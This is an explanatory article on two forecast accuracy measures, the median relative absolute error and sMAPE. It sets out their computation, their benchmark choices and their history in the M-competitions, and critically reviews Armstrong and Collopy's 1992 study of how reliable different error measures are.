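# MdRAE and sMAPE: two measures of forecast accuracy and their weaknesses

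## How forecasts are scored and what the M-competitions compared

Forecasters use the median relative absolute error (MdRAE) and the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) to compare the accuracy of forecasting methods across many time series, which are sets of values recorded at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales. The MdRAE is the median of a method's absolute errors after each is divided by the absolute error of a forecast that assumes no change. The sMAPE is the mean of the absolute errors after each is divided by the average of the forecast and the actual value. Both were among the measures used in the M3-Competition, one of a series of forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1981. Forecasters have disputed both measures since the M3-Competition.

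### Errors, horizons and hold-out data

A forecast starts from the last value the forecaster knows, called the forecast origin. The horizon is the number of periods from the origin to the period being forecast, so in a monthly series, a March forecast from a December origin has a horizon of three. The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982), the report on the first M-competition, uses this convention. Most measures drop the sign and use the absolute error, because errors of +50 and −50 would otherwise average to zero, as if the forecasts were perfect.

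To test a forecasting method without waiting for new data, testers hide the end of an existing series, fit the method to the earlier values, and compare its forecasts with the hidden ones. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* recommends these hold-out data as a realistic way to compare models. They are useful because a flexible enough model can fit the earlier values closely and still forecast badly. The first M-competition held back the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly one and the last 18 of each monthly one.

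Each method there forecast the whole hidden stretch from one starting point, which forecasters call a fixed origin. With a rolling origin, the tester instead moves the starting point forward through the hidden values and makes new forecasts at each step. This takes more computing but gives many errors per series, while a fixed origin gives only one for each horizon.

### The no-change forecast

The simplest forecast repeats the last known value at every horizon. It is the standard benchmark, and on some series it is hard to beat.

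The reason lies in a kind of series called a random walk, in which each new value equals the previous one plus a random shock that is zero on average:

A(t+1) = A(t) + shock(t+1)

In a random walk, the value after h periods is A(t), the value at the forecast origin, plus the sum of h shocks. The shocks can't be predicted from the past and their expected sum is zero, so the best forecast for every horizon is A(t). The errors of this no-change forecast tend to grow with the horizon as the shocks accumulate, but other methods can beat it only by chance.

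*Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) compares the no-change forecast with three standard machine-learning methods on simulated random-walk data. With a rolling origin, the no-change forecast had a root mean square error of 0.96, against 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest. Gaps that small on one simulated series are weak evidence, but it follows mathematically that no forecast has a lower expected squared error on a random walk without drift. With a fixed origin and a horizon of 60 steps, the gaps were wider. The no-change forecast scored 3.04, the random forest 3.18 and the neural network 35.22.

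Real series are rarely exact random walks, but exchange rates and share prices come close. Economists explain this by saying that a market price already reflects what the public knows, so only news can move it. Hewamalage and colleagues found that the designers of several neural networks had tested them on daily exchange rates without comparing them with the no-change forecast, which repeats the last rate. At a horizon of 720 days, one of these networks, Autoformer, had a published mean absolute error of 0.941, while the no-change forecast had an error of 0.694. Another, FiLM, had a published error of 0.669, slightly better than no change, but Hewamalage and colleagues got errors between 0.798 and 0.940 in five attempts to reproduce it.

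Repeating the last value works poorly for seasonal series, since December's toy sales are a poor forecast for January's. For these series the M-competitions used a variant called Naive2. It divides each value by an index for its month or quarter to remove the seasonal pattern, repeats the last adjusted value, and multiplies that by the index for the month or quarter being forecast to restore the pattern.

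### Why errors from different series do not average

Suppose a method forecasts two series, a country's output of about 2,000,000 (in millions of dollars) and a clinic's monthly admissions of about 200. It misses the first by 20,000, or 1%, and the second by 100, or 50%, so its mean absolute error is 10,050. If the method were improved until it forecast the clinic's admissions perfectly, its mean absolute error would fall only to 10,000, a reduction of about 0.5%.

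The root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error, makes this imbalance much worse. The output series outweighs the clinic by 200 to 1 in absolute error and by 40,000 to 1 in squared error.

Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, cite a 1982 survey that asked 145 experts how best to compare forecasting methods across series. Practitioners chose the RMSE more often than any other measure, and academics favoured it even more strongly. In 1986 the econometrician Arnold Zellner argued that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate in the first M-competition because it had the lowest RMSE.

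In 1988 the statistician Chris Chatfield reexamined the competition's data and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) reports the same problem with the mean square error, which is the square of the RMSE. Good scores in the competition came solely from a small number of series, because of scale. Zellner's winner may have been a good method, but its RMSE reflected its accuracy on a few series with large values.

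These objections don't apply to the RMSE on a single series, or on several series in the same unit where large errors do more harm. Armstrong and Collopy themselves thought it more useful to decision makers than the alternatives, because a firm's losses on surplus stock are in dollars, not percentages. The RMSE becomes a problem when it is used to judge which method forecasts best in general, across series whose units depend on how the data happened to be recorded.

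### Dividing by the data, or by a benchmark's error

One remedy is to divide each error by the actual value. Averaging the results gives the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. With A for the actual value, F for the forecast and n for the number of forecasts:

MAPE = (100 / n) × sum of ( |A − F| / A )

For the two series above, the MAPE is the average of 1% and 50%, or 25.5%. A perfect forecast for the clinic would lower it to 0.5%, so the clinic's accuracy now has a large effect on the score.

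Dividing the error by the actual value makes sense only where zero means "none", as with sales or people but not with temperatures in Celsius. It also gives enormous percentages when the actual value is close to zero. In the first M-competition, Makridakis and colleagues left out a few series on which the MAPE exceeded 1,000%. If values and forecasts cannot be negative, the percentage error is at most 100% for a forecast that is too low but has no limit for one that is too high. The sMAPE was an attempt to correct this imbalance by dividing by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

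Percentages also take no account of how far a series moved. An error of 5% is poor for a series that has hardly changed in years and excellent for one that has just doubled. The other remedy deals with both size and movement by dividing a method's error by the error of a benchmark forecast of the same value. The economist Henri Theil had done this with root mean square errors in the 1960s. Armstrong and Collopy proposed a simpler version, the relative absolute error (RAE), which divides the method's absolute error by that of the no-change forecast. An RAE below 1 means the method was more accurate than the no-change forecast.

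A ratio of this kind would have made it clear that Autoformer predicted exchange rates less accurately than the no-change forecast at 720 days. Its mean absolute error was about 1.36 times as large.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

Once the errors are free of units, hundreds of them still have to be combined into one number. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. The median is the middle value when they are sorted. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of all n values.

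Suppose a method's errors on five series are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 5 times those of the no-change forecast. The table gives the three summaries of these ratios, then the same summaries with the worst ratio changed from 5 to 50.

| Summary | Worst ratio 5 | Worst ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.56 | 10.56 |
| Geometric mean | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the first column, the method is 56% worse than the benchmark by the mean, level with it by the geometric mean and 20% better by the median, with all three correctly calculated from the same five numbers.

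The geometric mean suits ratios because a halving and a doubling cancel out. If a method has half the benchmark's error on one series and twice the benchmark's on another, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1, which seems fairer than the arithmetic mean of 1.25. But a single ratio of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and a single infinite ratio makes it infinite.

The median is not distorted by such extremes, as the second column shows, but it also barely responds to other changes in the ratios. If the method's worst ratio fell from 5 to 1, a large improvement, the median would still be 0.80.

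### The M-competitions

The M-competitions grew out of a dispute over a 1979 study in which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared a range of forecasting methods on 111 series. Simple methods held up well against elaborate ones. When they presented this result to the Royal Statistical Society, several statisticians refused to believe it. According to *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, by the statistician Rob Hyndman, Chatfield suggested that the pair were just not very skilled with Box-Jenkins models, an elaborate family of models that analysts at the time fitted to each series by hand.

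Makridakis replied with a bigger test in which specialists ran their own methods. Hyndman describes it as open to anyone, but *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) reports seven participants, all of whom Makridakis knew and invited by telephone or post. The contest took place in 1981, and the results, published in 1982, covered 24 methods. Three of these, including Box-Jenkins, ran on a sample of only 111 series. Box-Jenkins took an analyst more than an hour per series.

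The second competition was small, with 29 series. Makridakis and Hibon ran the third, M3, in 1998 and published it in 2000 as *The M3-Competition*. The fourth ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. The fifth, in 2020, had 8,229 participants from 101 countries, up from seven invited experts in 1981.

| Number of series | First M-competition | M3 | M4 |
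|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 181 | 645 | 23,000 |
| Quarterly | 203 | 756 | 24,000 |
| Monthly | 617 | 1,428 | 48,000 |
| Other intervals | 0 | 174 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,001 | 3,003 | 100,000 |

The series come from business, industry, economics, finance and demography. Hyndman points out that, oddly, every value in the first competition and M3 is positive. This let the organisers compute percentage errors, but it also makes the collections a poor guide to how such measures behave on data with zeros or negative numbers.

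The 1982 report gave five measures: the MAPE, the mean square error, the average ranking, the median absolute percentage error and "percentage better". It gave several on the grounds that the right one depends on the situation and on who is choosing. The order of the methods changed, sometimes considerably, from one measure to the next. The MAPE was the primary measure, according to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*.

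M3 also had five, which the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page lists:

- sMAPE, the mean of the symmetric percentage errors.
- Average ranking. One ranks all the methods on each series, with 1 for the most accurate, and averages each method's ranks.
- Median symmetric absolute percentage error, which uses the same percentages as sMAPE but takes the median.
- Percentage better, the share of forecasts in which a method has a smaller error than a benchmark, no matter by how much.
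- Median RAE, the MdRAE.

Average ranking and percentage better carried over from 1982, as did the two percentage errors, though with a new denominator. The mean square error, which Zellner's claim was based on, was dropped, and the MdRAE was added.

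## How MdRAE is computed against a no-change forecast

To compute an MdRAE, a tester needs three numbers from each series: its last known value, the method's forecast, and the value the series actually reached. In the example Armstrong and Collopy gave when they proposed the relative absolute error (RAE), these are 105, 120 and 115. The method missed by 5, and repeating the last value would have missed by 10, so the RAE is 5 / 10, or 0.5.

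With A and F as before, and B for the benchmark's forecast, which here is the last known value:

RAE = |A − F| / |A − B|

Converting both errors to percentages first would make no difference because the actual value cancels, so 5/115 divided by 10/115 is still 0.5. At a single horizon the RAE is therefore a ratio of two percentage errors, and the forecast's percentage error can be hard to judge without the no-change forecast's. *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error* (Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, 2017) describes a model of stock prices whose error of 1.3% sounds small but is slightly worse than the error from repeating the previous day's price, since the price moved by about 1.2% on an average day.

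### Five series and four summaries

The table applies the formula to five series, starting with Armstrong and Collopy's own.

| Series | Last value | Actual | Forecast | Method's error | No-change error | RAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 115 | 120 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 210 | 204 | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 51 | 54 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 92 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | 0 | infinite |

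Series 5 did not change, so the no-change forecast had zero error and computing the RAE means dividing by zero. Armstrong and Collopy handle such cases by Winsorizing, which here means raising any RAE below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowering any above 10 to 10. This gives Series 5 an RAE of 10. Armstrong and Collopy recommend always Winsorizing, though they concede that the right limits are debatable.

The five ratios, in order of size, are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 3 and 10. The MdRAE is the middle one, 0.6. If there were an even number of ratios, it would be the average of the middle two.

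MdRAE = median of (RAE₁, RAE₂, …, RAEₙ)

The geometric mean of the ratios (GMRAE) and Percent Better, which does not count ties as wins, are two other common summaries of the same pairs of errors.

GMRAE = (RAE₁ × RAE₂ × … × RAEₙ)^(1/n)

Percent Better = (100 / n) × number of forecasts with |A − F| < |A − B|

| Summary of the five series | Value | Method compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| MdRAE | 0.60 | 40% better |
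| Percent Better | 60% | better on three series of five |
| GMRAE, Winsorized | 1.29 | 29% worse |
| Arithmetic mean of RAEs, Winsorized | 2.90 | 190% worse |

The method beats the benchmark on two of these measures and loses on the other two. Logarithms show why, since the GMRAE is the exponential of the average logarithm of the ratios. The three wins, on series 1, 2 and 4, have logarithms of −0.69, −0.51 and −0.92, which add up to −2.12, while series 5 alone has +2.30. A 1% error on a series that barely moved therefore outweighs three wins, one of which cut the error from 20 to 8. Without series 5, the GMRAE would be 0.77.

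The +2.30 also doesn't depend on how bad the forecast was. A forecast of 1,001 or 2,000 for series 5 would have had the same infinite ratio, which Winsorizing would have reduced to 10. If the upper limit were 100, the GMRAE would rise to 2.05, while the MdRAE would stay at 0.6.

In this example the MdRAE is probably the better guide, because the GMRAE's result depends on a limit that the tester chose. The MdRAE would be the worse guide on a set where the method's large ratios came from really bad forecasts, because those ratios hardly affect the median.

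### The link between MdRAE and Percent Better

With an odd number of forecasts, the MdRAE is below 1 exactly when Percent Better is above 50%.

To prove this, call the number of forecasts 2k + 1 and sort their RAEs from smallest to largest, so that the median is number k + 1 in the list. A forecast beats the benchmark exactly when its RAE is below 1. If the median is below 1, the k RAEs before it are too, so at least k + 1 forecasts, more than half, beat the benchmark. Conversely, if more than half the forecasts beat the benchmark, at least k + 1 RAEs are below 1. These come first in the sorted list, so they include the median.

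Winsorizing does not change the result, because neither limit moves a ratio from one side of 1 to the other. The proof assumes that every forecast has a ratio, but the ratio is undefined when both errors are zero. For the link to hold, the tester has to count such a forecast as a tie, with an RAE of 1.

So Percent Better already shows whether a method beats the benchmark on more than half the forecasts, and the MdRAE adds the size of the typical gain or loss. If the RAE of series 2 were 0.95 instead of 0.6, Percent Better would still be 60%, but the MdRAE would be 0.95, a typical advantage of only 5%.

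With an even number of forecasts, MdRAE and Percent Better can lead to different conclusions only when Percent Better is exactly 50%. One of the two middle ratios is then below 1 and the other is not, so their average can fall on either side of 1. For example, ratios of 0.4, 0.5, 1.2 and 3 give an MdRAE of 0.85, while ratios of 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 3 give 1.2, though the method beats the no-change forecast two times out of four in both cases. Winsorizing can also change the median in this situation. With ratios of 0.4, 0.5 and two infinite ones, the MdRAE is infinite without the upper limit and 5.25 with it.

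*Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) points out that a Percent Better below 50% is not necessarily a bad result when two methods often make the same forecast. If a method's RAEs are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, its Percent Better is only 40%, although it is more accurate than the benchmark twice and less accurate only once. Its MdRAE is 1, which at least correctly shows that the typical forecast is as accurate as the benchmark.

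### Units, temperatures and negative numbers

The RAE does not depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a tester converts every value x in a series, and every forecast of it, to cx + d, where c is not zero. The method's error becomes

|(cA + d) − (cF + d)| = |c| × |A − F|

The constant d has dropped out. The benchmark's error is also multiplied by |c|, so |c| cancels in the ratio and the RAE is unchanged.

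The RAE formula uses only differences between values, so it works with negative values and with temperatures, where percentage errors make no sense. If the last reading was −1°C, the forecast was 1°C and the actual temperature was 3°C, the forecast is off by 2 degrees, the no-change forecast is off by 4, and the RAE is 0.5. In Fahrenheit the three values are 30.2, 33.8 and 37.4, the errors are 3.6 and 7.2, and the RAE is still 0.5. The percentage error is 67% in Celsius but under 10% in Fahrenheit.

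The argument holds only if the benchmark forecast converts in the same way as the data. A forecast equal to the last known value does, but a Naive2 forecast does so only when the conversion multiplies the data by a constant. Naive2 divides each value by a seasonal index, so adding a constant to the series doesn't shift its forecasts by that same constant, and the RAE changes. For monthly temperatures, a benchmark that repeats the value from the same month of the previous year would be safer.

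### Several horizons

Armstrong and Collopy define the MdRAE separately for each forecast horizon, as a median across series. On the 617 monthly series of the first M-competition, a method would have 18 MdRAEs, one per horizon, each the median of 617 ratios.

Pooling all the ratios into a single median gives the monthly series too much weight. In that competition they would supply 80% of the 13,816 ratios, though they made up only 62% of the series. The ratios are also far from independent. With a fixed origin, the same last value is the benchmark at all 18 monthly horizons, so if that value is an outlier, the method gains an undeserved advantage at nearly every one.

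In the discussion accompanying Armstrong and Collopy's *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992), Chatfield and the forecasting researcher Robert Fildes objected to comparisons that rely on a single origin for each series. Fildes reported that this concern had proved "all too correct" on a set of telecommunications series. Rolling origins reduce the problem.

Some software takes the median over the periods of one series instead of across series. NumXL's *MdRAE Median Relative Absolute Error*, a spreadsheet function's manual page, defines the benchmark for non-seasonal data as the value one period earlier. The benchmark has to start from the same origin as the method, so this definition is right for forecasts made one period ahead. For forecasts made six months ahead it is unfair, because the benchmark uses five more months of data than the method. On a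 random walk, the spread of the accumulated shocks grows with the square root of the horizon, so the best possible six-month forecast would have errors about 2.4 times as large as this benchmark's.

Armstrong and Collopy's own way of combining horizons is the cumulative RAE, which adds up the errors on a series before dividing:

CumRAE = (sum over horizons of |A − F|) / (sum over horizons of |A − B|)

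Suppose a series goes from 100 to 101, 103 and 106, and a method forecasts 103, 104 and 105 for those three periods. The method's absolute errors are 2, 1 and 1, and those of the no-change forecast are 1, 3 and 6. The three RAEs are 2, 0.33 and 0.17, but the cumulative RAE is 4 / 10, or 0.4. It is an average of the separate ratios weighted by the benchmark's errors, so the third period counts six times as much as the first. Since no-change errors tend to grow with the horizon, a cumulative RAE mostly reflects accuracy at the longer horizons. Its advantage is that a sum of several benchmark errors is much less likely than a single one to be close to zero. The tester then Winsorizes the cumulative ratios and takes their median or geometric mean across series.

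Theil's U2 is an older ratio that uses root mean square errors. For one forecast it is identical to the RAE. Over several horizons it gives more weight to large misses, and in the example above it is 0.36 instead of 0.4. The two produced almost the same rankings in Armstrong and Collopy's 1992 study, and the main argument for the RAE was that people could understand it. Only 2% of the 145 experts in the 1982 survey had preferred U2. Armstrong and Collopy had already devised the RAE when they came across U2 in a book that Armstrong had written. Theil's U1 is a different statistic that does not compare a method with a no-change forecast. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* gives an example in which U1 is better for the forecasts with the larger error in every period.

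### Which no-change forecast to divide by

On seasonal data, the RAE depends heavily on how "no change" is defined. Suppose a toy shop sold 150 items in January and 300 the following December. Its sales usually run at 1.5 times their average level in December and 0.8 times in January. Naive2 divides 300 by 1.5 and multiplies by 0.8 to forecast 160 for the next January. The shop actually sells 170 that month, and the method under test had forecast 155, an error of 15.

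| Benchmark | Its forecast | Its error | RAE of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 300 | 130 | 0.12 |
| Same month of the previous year | 150 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Naive2 | 160 | 10 | 1.50 |

The same forecast can have one-eighth the error of one benchmark and 1.5 times the error of another. On a clearly seasonal series, almost any method that allows for the season will look very accurate against the plain last value, and Percent Better will be close to 100% for all of them, so it is no use for comparing them. For such series, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the value from the same season of the previous cycle as the minimum benchmark. Naive2 is usually harder to beat than this benchmark when the level of a series has shifted during the year, because it uses the latest value.

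In their 1992 study, Armstrong and Collopy divided by the error of the plain no-change forecast, even for quarterly series, and included the seasonally adjusted version among the 13 methods they compared. M3 most likely used Naive2 as its benchmark, but the evidence is indirect. The University of Nicosia's summary lists the median RAE without naming its benchmark. *M3Forecast*, Bergmeir and Hyndman's archive of the forecasts by M3's original methods, includes a set from Naive2, which was the organisers' standard no-change forecast for seasonal data. The choice of benchmark makes no difference for the 645 yearly series, because Naive2 repeats the last value when there is no seasonal pattern. It matters a lot for the 2,184 quarterly and monthly series, because a method compared with Naive2 earns no credit merely for getting the season right.

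Software allows even more choice of benchmark. sktime's *median_relative_absolute_error*, a function in a Python forecasting library, accepts any benchmark forecast the user supplies, and its example uses the method's forecast multiplied by 1.1. R Documentation's *Relative Absolute Error* describes a function whose benchmark is the mean of the actual values, which no forecaster could have known in advance. For the six rising values in its example, the function returns 0.17. The cumulative RAE against a one-step no-change forecast is 0.29 for the five values that have a predecessor.

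Changing the benchmark can also change which of two methods has the lower MdRAE. The table gives the absolute errors of methods P and Q, and of two possible benchmarks, on three series.

| | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 | MdRAE against X | MdRAE against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 10 | 20 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Method Q | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Benchmark X | 40 | 40 | 40 | | |
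| Benchmark Y | 4 | 160 | 80 | | |

P has the lower MdRAE when X is the benchmark and Q has the lower MdRAE when Y is, although neither method's forecasts have changed. The median ratio for P comes from series 2 with one benchmark and from series 3 with the other. According to Davydenko and Fildes, the GMRAE is the only one of the usual summaries of relative errors whose ranking does not depend on the benchmark. A geometric mean of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so changing the benchmark divides every method's geometric mean error by the same new number. P has a GMRAE of 0.57 against X and 0.62 against Y, while Q has 0.75 and 0.81, so P's figure is 24% below Q's with either benchmark.

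## How MdRAE did in tests on M-competition series

The rankings of P and Q came from three invented series. In a 1992 study, Armstrong and Collopy tested how far forecasters can trust such rankings on real data, comparing the MdRAE with five other measures: the GMRAE, Percent Better, the MAPE, the median absolute percentage error (median APE) and the RMSE.

Armstrong and Collopy sorted annual series from the first M-competition into subsamples of 18, each with a similar mix of demographic, macroeconomic, industry and company data, and used five of the subsamples, or 90 series. They did the same with quarterly series in subsamples of 20 (one had 21), for a total of 101 series. They compared 11 forecasting methods on the annual series. Five were versions of exponential smoothing, which averages past values, giving older ones less weight. Two combined the other methods' forecasts, and the remaining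 four were a straight-line trend, a moving average, a Bayesian method and an automatic procedure known as AEP. For the quarterly series, they added two methods that allow for seasonal patterns.

### Repeating the ranking on other series

Their main test was of reliability. If a forecaster ranks the 11 methods by MdRAE on one subsample and again on another, do the methods come out in the same order? Armstrong and Collopy answered with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for two identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. With d for the difference between a method's two ranks and m for the number of methods:

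rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m × (m² − 1))

Each figure in the table is the average of ten correlations, one for each pair of the five subsamples, except in the last column, which averages the other four columns.

| Measure | Quarterly, 1 quarter ahead | Quarterly, 8 quarters ahead | Annual, 1 year ahead | Annual, 6 years ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent Better | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
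| MdRAE | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| GMRAE | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| MAPE | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Median APE | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| RMSE | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

With 11 methods, a correlation of 0.58 means that a typical method moves about three places in the ranking between subsamples. At 0.70 it moves about two and a half places, and at 0.20 about four. Shuffling the methods at random would move them about four and a half places. None of these rankings is very stable, and Armstrong, in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001), concluded from these results that 18 series are too few.

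The MdRAE's average reliability of 0.58 combines good results on annual series with mediocre ones on quarterly series, where the MAPE gave clearly more repeatable rankings. The no-change benchmark ignores seasonality, but this may not explain the weaker quarterly results, because the MdRAE was hardly more reliable eight quarters after the origin, when the season is the same again, than after one quarter. Armstrong and Collopy noted, without saying why, that reliability was lower on quarterly data in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were for the MAPE.

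To show what the differences were worth, they calculated how many series each measure would need to match the statistical significance of Percent Better on 18 series. The answers were 18 for the GMRAE, 19 for the MdRAE, 49 for the MAPE, 55 for the median APE and 170 for the RMSE. The usual significance test multiplies the correlation by √(N − 1). For Percent Better, Armstrong and Collopy took N as 18 and got 0.82 × √17, or 3.38. They then looked for the N that would give 3.38 with each of the other correlations. For the MAPE:

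N = (3.38 / 0.49)² + 1 ≈ 49

This is a mistake, because N in that test is the number of things ranked, which here is 11 methods, however many series there are. The calculation also uses only the forecasts for one year ahead, where the MdRAE had its highest score. The same formula applied to forecasts one quarter ahead would give 46 series for the MdRAE and 21 for the MAPE.

Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to work out how much longer a test must be to reach a given reliability. The formula gives about 22 series for the MdRAE, 85 for the MAPE and 233 for the RMSE to match Percent Better's reliability of 0.82 at one year ahead. These figures are rough, because the formula assumes that a score is an average over series and the MdRAE is a median. They still suggest that the MdRAE's advantage over the MAPE on short annual forecasts is real, if the correlations are right.

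The gap between 0.58 for the MdRAE and 0.53 for the GMRAE is far too small to mean anything. When two rankings of 11 methods are unrelated, their correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The ten correlations behind each figure come from only five subsamples, and the 11 methods are not independent, since five are closely related and two are combinations of the others.

An unpublished follow-up described by Armstrong gives another reason to doubt the precision of these numbers. He and Collopy repeated the test on annual series using the median of the percentage errors that sMAPE averages. Rankings by this median had a reliability of 0.75 at one year and 0.69 at six, against 0.79 and 0.72 for the MdRAE. Armstrong concluded that it was no more reliable than the MdRAE. The MdRAE's figures are identical to those of 1992, so the subsamples were probably the same. In 1992, the ordinary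 median APE had a reliability of 0.46 at one year. The two medians are almost the same when errors are small. If the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 105, the error is 5% of the actual value and 4.9% of the average of the two. Such a small difference should not raise reliability from 0.46 to 0.75 unless many of the errors were large or the reliabilities are mostly noise.

Even an exact figure for reliability would be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues, who chose not to run this test on a measure of their own, point out that rankings can repeat only if the methods themselves perform stably on different series, and that such methods are hard to find. If the straight-line trend were the best method on one subsample, whose series happened to keep growing, and the worst on the next, an accurate ranking would change and the measure would look unreliable. Conversely, ranking the methods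 alphabetically would give a perfect reliability of 1 without measuring accuracy.

A constant bias can make a measure's rankings more stable. The MAPE, for instance, consistently favours methods that tend to forecast low. This may partly explain its good scores on quarterly series, though Armstrong and Collopy did not check. Their subsamples had similar mixes of data, which helps with the problem of the trend but not with bias.

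### Agreement between the measures

Armstrong and Collopy also examined whether each measure captures accuracy, which they called construct validity. There is no independent record of which method is most accurate, so they compared the six rankings with one another. On one set of 18 annual series, with forecasts one year ahead, the average correlation between two rankings was 0.34. The MdRAE's ranking had a correlation of 0.06 with the median APE's and −0.31 with the RMSE's, so methods that ranked higher by RMSE tended to rank lower by MdRAE.

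On all 90 annual series, the average agreement between the measures' rankings rose to 0.68. The MdRAE agreed almost perfectly with the median APE (0.96) and the GMRAE (0.95), and well with the RMSE (0.79). Armstrong and Collopy reasoned that adding series would not have brought the rankings together if the measures captured unrelated things. With 90 series, then, the choice among the MdRAE, GMRAE and median APE hardly mattered for one-year forecasts, though it had mattered a great deal with 18.

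The exception was Percent Better, whose correlation with the MdRAE fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58. This is consistent with the link between the two measures, which concerns only whether a method beats the benchmark. Two methods that both beat it can still rank in a different order on each measure.

Armstrong and Collopy also averaged each method's ranks on the six measures into a consensus ranking and compared every measure with it. Averaged over the four horizons, the correlation with the consensus was 0.90 for the MAPE, 0.89 for the median APE and GMRAE, 0.88 for the MdRAE, 0.69 for Percent Better and 0.62 for the RMSE. The MdRAE's correlation was again lowest for forecasts one quarter ahead, at 0.69. These figures are all somewhat too high because each measure's own ranks make up a sixth of the consensus.

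Two published commentators on the study disliked this test. Dennis Ahlburg, who worked on population forecasts, would have given consensus less weight because it counts against any measure with a different purpose, such as one that penalises large errors more heavily. Fildes thought that agreement between measures depends more on the data than on whether a measure is valid. He wrote that if two sound measures disagree, researchers should report the disagreement and keep both. These objections seem right, because the RMSE's low score might come from its noisiness or from the extra weight it gives to large errors. Armstrong and Collopy themselves mention both possibilities.

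### Ratings and advice

Armstrong and Collopy then rated the measures on five criteria. They based the ratings for reliability and construct validity on the tests, and the other three on their own judgement.

| Measure | Reliability | Construct validity | Protection against outliers | Sensitivity | Relationship to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MdRAE | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| GMRAE | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
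| Percent Better | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Median APE | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| MAPE | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Fair |
| RMSE | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good | Good |

Sensitivity here means that a small improvement in a method shows up in its score. The two researchers had learned the value of sensitivity while building a rule-based forecasting system, which took them about 500 runs over three years. Medians were little help in choosing between versions of the rules. MdRAE's rating for decisions is poor because an RAE treats a cut in the error from 40 to 20 as equal to a cut from 10 to 5, although the first probably saves a firm more money.

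They recommended the MdRAE for choosing between methods when only a few series are available. With many series they preferred the median APE, because reliability then matters less and percentages are somewhat closer to what decision makers need. For tuning a single method's settings they recommended the GMRAE, since the RMSE is unreliable and the MAPE favours low forecasts.

The case for using the MdRAE with few series is weak. Armstrong and Collopy argued that it is as reliable and valid as the GMRAE and better protected against outliers. They tested whether rankings from small subsamples match the full-sample ranking, but they used the GMRAE, so the study doesn't show how the MdRAE would have done. Taking the full-sample ranking by median APE as the truth, the GMRAE's subsample rankings had an average correlation with it of 0.85 on annual series and only 0.41 on quarterly ones. Using the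 consensus of all six measures instead raised the quarterly figure to 0.56 and lowered the annual one to 0.81.

### Fildes's study and the commentaries

The same issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting* carried a second study, Fildes's *The evaluation of extrapolative forecasting methods* (1992), which favoured the geometric root mean square error. Despite its name, this is the geometric mean of the absolute errors, because the squares and the root cancel:

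(e₁² × e₂² × … × eₙ²)^(1/2n) = (|e₁| × |e₂| × … × |eₙ|)^(1/n)

Dividing a method's figure by the no-change forecast's figure gives the GMRAE, apart from the Winsorizing. So the two studies agreed on the GMRAE for at least some purposes, but only Armstrong and Collopy preferred a median for choosing between methods.

Fildes used very different data, which Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008) describe in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data* as 263 monthly series from a single US state, each counting the telephone circuits of one type in service in one locality. About two thirds of the series fall steadily. Exponential smoothing and no-change forecasts did badly on them whatever the error measure, and Fildes concluded that forecasters should evaluate their own data and not rely on earlier competitions. Armstrong and Collopy used a single origin per series, the practice Fildes objected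 to, so their reliability figures indicate whether a ranking would repeat on other series, but not whether it would repeat on the same series a year later.

*Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* (Fildes, Hibon and colleagues, 1998) confirmed that Robust Trend was the best method on the telephone data, but found that single and damped exponential smoothing beat it on the 1,001 series of the first M-competition. A ranking that is repeatable within one collection can therefore be wrong for another. A ranking can also change with how forecasters fit the methods. On the telephone data, Fildes and colleagues had found Holt's version of exponential smoothing more accurate than the damped version, with average MAPEs of 8.05% and 9.72%. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz fitted both more carefully and reversed the order, with 7.37% for Holt's version and 6.84% for the damped one.

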